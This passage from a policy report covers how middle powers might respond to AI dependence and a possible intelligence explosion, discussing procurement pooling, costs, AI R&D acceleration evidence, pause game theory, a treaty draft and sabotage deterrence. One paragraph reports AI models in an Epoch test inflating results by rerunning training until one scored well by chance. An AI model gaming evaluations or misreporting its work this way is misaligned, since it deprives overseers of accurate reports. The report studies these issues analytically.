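Its best idea is to use money that governments already spend. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money on offer for gigafactories. If several governments promised to buy a set amount from each other's suppliers, companies could borrow against those orders and start building. This would require no new European tax, but trade rules limit how far governments can discriminate against foreign companies.

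Binding purchases could also lock hospitals into inferior products, a concern Leicht raises about national developers. The risk is worth taking for a power station's control system, where losing access from abroad could be disastrous, but not for software that writes letters. Governments could reduce the risk by setting a minimum performance standard and cancelling the order if suppliers failed to meet it.

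The full plan would need several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings acknowledges that European and national funds can plausibly provide only tens of billions. Washington might also object and restrict the chips Noetra depends on. But modular sovereignty is easier to start than Leicht's project because each part is useful on its own. If the shared model failed, the countries would still have spare computers for essential services and contracts that let them change suppliers.

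Chatham House (2026), a paper on defence, is more hopeful about funding and suggests that high military spending and an investment boom in AI with both civilian and military uses may give smaller countries a chance to catch up. This would mainly help countries with large defence budgets, and it could tie civilian services to systems that armies want to keep secret.

### A small state with little money

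Most of this literature is about countries like Germany, Japan and Canada. Leicht and Ball distinguish these middle powers from the least developed nations because middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies that AI can transform. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage. Many of them have been moving towards skilled digital work, which AI may disrupt most.

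Cautious adoption with some simple hedging suits such a state best. It can use cheap models for most work, buy access to a frontier model only where the difference in quality matters, and keep a tested copy of an open-weight model on computers that it controls or shares with its neighbours. In May 2026, a million tokens of output (the pieces of words that models produce) cost $1.15 with MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and $25 with Claude Opus 4.6. If 10,000 officials each generated a million tokens a year, the annual cost would be $11,500 with MiniMax and $250,000 with Claude. Training the officials would probably cost more than either.

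A smaller state should not pay for its own general-purpose model. At Leicht's prices, a cluster the size of Noetra's would cost at least $2.5 billion, not counting the cost of training. Adapting an open-weight model to a local language would provide most of the benefit and be much cheaper. Specialising makes sense only for a country that already has something valuable to sell, as Kazakhstan does with its uranium. That country should ask for access to AI as part of the price.

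Pooling could help poorer states a great deal, depending on the terms. Under the Brookings proposal, only countries that contribute money, energy, data or purchases could use the shared computers and technology, which would exclude some of the poorest. Under an "Airbus for AI" proposal in the Taipei Times (2025), middle powers would train a family of open base models and make them free to everyone. A small state could use these models without joining the project, but would have no say in their design. Small states could also buy services jointly with their neighbours, since a supplier that ignores a country of two million people may negotiate with a group of 50 million.

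Joining Pax Silica could be worthwhile for a poor country if it brings investment, but the country should first find out whether it would have to give up cheap Chinese models. Such a country has little to bargain with, so it may do better to sign narrow agreements for particular projects without promising loyalty to either side.

The table compares the options. Where no source gives a figure, the lead time or cost is a rough judgment.

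| Option and example | Lead time | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align: United Arab Emirates | Months to sign, years to build | $20 billion for the Emirates; little to join Pax Silica | The superpower can change its terms or demand exclusivity |
| Hedge: Singapore, India, Kazakhstan | One to three years to write flexible contracts and train staff | Mostly skilled staff and duplicate systems | Either superpower can force a choice |
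| Specialise: Netherlands, South Korea | A few years to improve an existing industry, decades to create one | Billions, usually from companies | Profits do not guarantee political leverage |
| Build a national model: South Korea, Japan | Two to four years | From $1.1 billion for India's AI programme to tens of billions | Dependence on American chips; models stay behind the frontier |
| Pool computing: EU gigafactories | About 40 months from announcement to first operation | €30 billion, including €10 billion of public money | Members argue over sites, money and control |
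| Build a shared frontier model: Leicht's project | About two years after launch, if all goes well | About $500 billion, plus $100 billion for each six months of delay | The United States could block it, and members could leave |
| Adopt foreign models quickly | Months for access, years to reorganise work | Software, training and new procedures | The more successful it is, the more harm a cut-off does |
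| Keep an open-weight fallback | Weeks to install, months to test and practise | Computers and a small technical team | It falls behind if developers stop publishing |
| Combine strategies: modular sovereignty | Months for purchasing agreements, years for shared models | Several hundred billion dollars for the full plan, much less for parts of it | Countries have to coordinate despite American pressure |

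## If progress becomes much faster: plans made for an intelligence explosion

A national AI model takes two to four years to build, and the EU expects its first gigafactories about 40 months after announcing them. These plans assume that AI will keep improving at roughly its recent pace. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI systems speed up the research. This could lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at virtually every kind of mental work. Governments might then have weeks to make choices that now take them years.

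### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares the growth of human and AI research effort. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year because it depends on people, but the AI equivalent grows far faster. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much computation to train leading models, need only about a third as much for the same result, and gain roughly another factor of three from improvements after the main training. Together, these gains multiply AI research effort by about 40 a year.

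This growth matters little while AI does a small part of the research. But if AI can replace human researchers, and its total effort becomes comparable to theirs, the combined effort will grow nearly as fast as the AI part. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

To show what that would mean for leaders, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

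Faster technological progress would leave people less time to respond, because they would still think, talk and learn at the old speed, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may help explain why it held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through a century of inventions while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

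In the hospital example, a tenfold acceleration might cut the decision window from 180 days to 18. If AI tools let the prepared government detect and assess the danger ten times faster, but the cabinet still takes five days and the repairs still take 90, the response takes 97.5 days, almost 80 days too long. If AI also makes the repairs ten times faster, the total falls to 16.5 days, which is just in time. The unprepared government would be late even with perfect tools, because its cabinet needs 50 days to decide.

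The window might not shrink this much. If the leading company alone had automated its research, its rivals would fall further behind, and each capability might take longer to reach an open-weight model. But the company would reach the next dangerous capability sooner, so ministers would have to deal with several at once.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments, such as drug development. Even a brilliant discovery must also go through the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The larger uncertainty is whether AI can replace human researchers at all. Several groups tested this directly in 2026.

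### Can AI do AI research yet?

Two AI models did poorly in the most direct test of whether AI can automate AI research, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI asked them to invent a better way of improving a model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a technique that did not improve performance.

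Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would therefore have to check everything the models reported. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still could not match it.

This was a hard comparison, because the human method was a published success and most ideas that human researchers try also fail. But other tests had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving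 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models also had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The companies' own accounts sound very different. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, on its own from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic has said that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its incremental research between major breakthroughs. Both companies sell these models, so they have good reason to make them sound impressive.

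Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators worked inside the company for 11 weeks without payment, interviewing staff and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure for all developers together is 1.4.

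A company can double its pace of research without an AI that has original ideas, because much of research is programming, testing and tuning, which AI already does well. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used AI to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the speed that those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The experiment covered only one task with an easily measured goal, so it is weak evidence about research that depends on choosing the right question.

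Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more alarming conclusion. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods, so if AI has doubled the overall pace, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times faster than they would without AI. Finding better methods requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments has not increased, labour must have sped up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. If faster research produces better models that speed up research further, Cotra calculates that extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

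Each step of this estimate adds uncertainty, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. People are also poor judges of how much a tool helps them. But forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI speeds up progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 15% to 30% this year.

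The evidence supports planning for a faster pace now and treating a tenfold acceleration as a serious possibility. The AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. If a law took that long today, AI would progress as much in that time as it would have in about 55 months at the old pace, based on the 1.4-fold rate for all developers, or about 74 months based on Anthropic's rate.

A government would also have trouble noticing a further acceleration. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of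 15 July had been low, but said they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. That judgment came 113 days after the date it concerned. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so a foreign minister who read it could not check its conclusion.

### Forethought's plan for middle powers

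If AI progress accelerated inside American companies, allies could fall far behind before their own programmes had produced anything. Forethought, the research organisation that published Vaintrob's analysis of slow government adoption, has proposed a two-stage plan for this, in which success at either stage would be enough. Middle powers would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they could. They would then use that leverage to ensure that American superintelligence refused to help anyone disempower them.

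The first stage relies partly on ordinary strategies, such as hosting data centres and treating China as an alternative supplier. Forethought hopes that most of the money from AI will go to those who have what AI needs to be useful, including factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. It also suggests buying large stakes in AI companies once they are listed, and preserving nuclear forces that could survive a first strike.

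Forethought's most drastic idea is to give allies a "kill switch". They would keep supplying chips to the United States in return for an agreed means of destroying American data centres if Washington cut off their access to AI. The aim is to stop the United States from breaking the deal once superintelligence has made allied chips unnecessary. An American president seems very unlikely to accept this, and carrying out the threat might start a war.

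The second stage seems to require less of the United States. America could grow as rich as it liked, but its most capable AI systems would never attack another country or interfere with its sovereignty. Forethought acknowledges that a future president might retrain the system, switch it off or build another one without the restriction. A binding promise would have to prevent all of these, so Americans would have to give an AI permanent military and political power. Foreign inspectors would also have to judge whether the people and other AI systems in the country could ever overpower that AI, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

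A weaker version is worth pursuing. Allies could ask to see the rules that developers write for models used by the American government, and insist that military AI obey international law. Neither step would bind a determined president, but a refusal would at least be informative. Forethought wants allies to begin now, because their bargaining power will shrink as the American lead grows. If they wait for proof of superintelligence, they may have little left to offer. A prime minister could make the request at the next summit.

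### When stopping serves a state's own interest

Middle powers could also press the leading countries to stop. The usual objection is that neither superpower would stop, because the other would then win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to work out when that objection fails.

Roussel and colleagues' model has two players, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. If a racing state wins, it keeps control with probability *s*, which they set at 0.85. Pausing raises *s* to 1 but slows the state down. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. (This *W* is unrelated to the decision window.) Both players lose *C* if either one loses control.

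Let Δ be the frontrunner's lead and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

and the laggard with probability 1 − *P*. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by $e^{(1-s)/\sigma}$. If state *i* wins with probability $p_i$ against state *j*, its expected payoff is

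$$p_i\,[s_i - (1-s_i)C] + (1-p_i)\,[s_j(1-W) - (1-s_j)C]$$

Suppose the two states are level (Δ = 0), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), σ is 0.1, and loss of control is three times as bad as winning is good (*C* = 3). Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. But with a 15% risk of catastrophe, victory is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40, so the expected payoff is about 0.82 × 0.40 = 0.33. The payoffs for the other combinations are calculated the same way.

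| A state's expected payoff | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| It races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best by pausing if it expects the other to pause, and by racing if it expects the other to race. The obstacle is therefore trust. More generally, a state whose rival pauses should pause too if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)(1-q) - 1$$

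where *q* is its chance of winning if both make the same choice. In this example, the condition holds when *C* is at least 1.59. To stop even while its rival races, the state needs

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma} - 1\right)(1-q) - 1$$

which gives 8.86. Leaders who believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction would presumably put *C* well above that. Leaders who see it mainly as a powerful weapon might put it below 1.59, and they would race whatever anyone promised.

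The results depend heavily on the inputs. The 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. If the risk were 5%, the first threshold would rise from 1.59 to 2.93. If the loser kept some of the benefits, with *W* at 0.7, the threshold would fall to 0.81, so a believable promise to share the gains could make a pause easier. President Trump's public position is closer to a *W* of 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

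The model doesn't include time, but its formulas suggest that an early agreement would be easier to keep. If the lead, Δ, rises from 0 to 0.1, the frontrunner's threshold for joining a pause falls to 0.39, but the laggard's rises to 2.79. With *C* at 2, two equal rivals could both pause and neither would gain by cheating, but if one had a lead of 0.1, the other would prefer to race. If AI research is about to accelerate much more in one country than in the other, the superpowers should negotiate before that happens.

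Roussel and colleagues argue that the conditions for a pause may be closer than people assume, citing polls, expert statements and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence is modest, since a government can fund an institute without being willing to give up a lead. The model also treats each country as one rational player, leaving out elections, companies and middle powers, and it does not cover how a state would find out that its rival was cheating.

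### A draft agreement with inspectors

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until scientists can make it safe, which might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Much of their proposal is about verification.

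| Size of training run, in computing operations | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes a model carries systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the permitted amount of computation in training. People could keep using existing models. But anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. Because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same computation, the coalition would also ban some research and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations.

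Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful technology and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create opportunities for authoritarian control. The research ban looks like the weakest part because people can work out ideas on paper, which is harder to monitor than chips that are large, expensive and made by a few companies.

A pause by the United States alone would achieve little. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, somebody in another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The agreement would therefore have to cover nearly every country, although the United States and China would initially be the only members of its executive council. States with particular leverage over AI could join the council later. The Netherlands, which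 makes chipmaking machines, and South Korea, which makes memory, would have a good claim because the coalition could hardly track new chips without them.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, because rapid feedback and the spread of chips would make a later halt harder to enforce. They believed the plan would work if governments adopted it in 2025. Epoch AI's evidence indicates that there was still time to begin in October 2026, but METR's findings suggest that there may not be for long. Governments could start registering chips before they agreed on a halt, and the register would also help them enforce weaker rules.

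### Deterrence by sabotage

If states cannot agree to stop, they might stop each other by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. It would sabotage the project first, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and bombing data centres if those failed. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter states from attempting such a project. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

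It has a major advantage over a treaty because rivals don't have to trust each other or sign anything. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, and an AI project has no equally visible event to respond to. A rival would have to discover the project, decide that it was close to a dangerous breakthrough and act before the resulting system could defend itself. A spy agency would usually have less information than METR's evaluators, who worked inside Anthropic with the company's permission and still produced an estimate that ranged from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling.

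Rendall and colleagues explain why such uncertainty is dangerous. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they may disagree about how far an AI system changes the balance of power. Each side might then go to war believing it would win. A state might also attack because it feared a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines, even if the fear was unfounded. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to discover such mistakes, and they might be tempted to delegate the decision to a machine.

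Deterrence works only if the superpowers settle what would provoke sabotage well before either suspects a breakthrough. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making the escalation steps clear in advance and building data centres away from cities. Most middle powers could not carry out such sabotage, but they would suffer from it if their banks and hospitals relied on the damaged data centres. They therefore have good reason to ask for access to the superpowers' warning channels and to keep a tested fallback, as they would need to for any other cut-off.

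### Rehearsing the race

Nobody has had to manage an intelligence explosion, so simulations are one of the few ways to see how people might behave in one. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri describe *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise that facilitators had run 43 times over four years. Teams represent governments and leading AI companies, and choose which capabilities to develop and which policies to pursue while trying to work out what the others are doing. A single session covers years of AI development, so players must make major decisions in minutes.

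Players often fell into races, which made the simulated world less stable. They also reached international agreements in many games, but these were often fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a lead does little good if a rival can steal the model. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. The facilitators came to see cooperation between rivals as crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

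These are the facilitators' impressions of a game they designed to show the dangers of a race, so we cannot infer from them how often real leaders would race or cooperate. The facilitators also did not set out to measure the effect of time pressure by comparing hurried players with players who had more time to think.

A government could make that comparison itself by giving two groups of officials the same warning about a foreign model. One group would have a week to respond and the other an hour. Ministers could then settle in advance the decisions that the hurried group got wrong.
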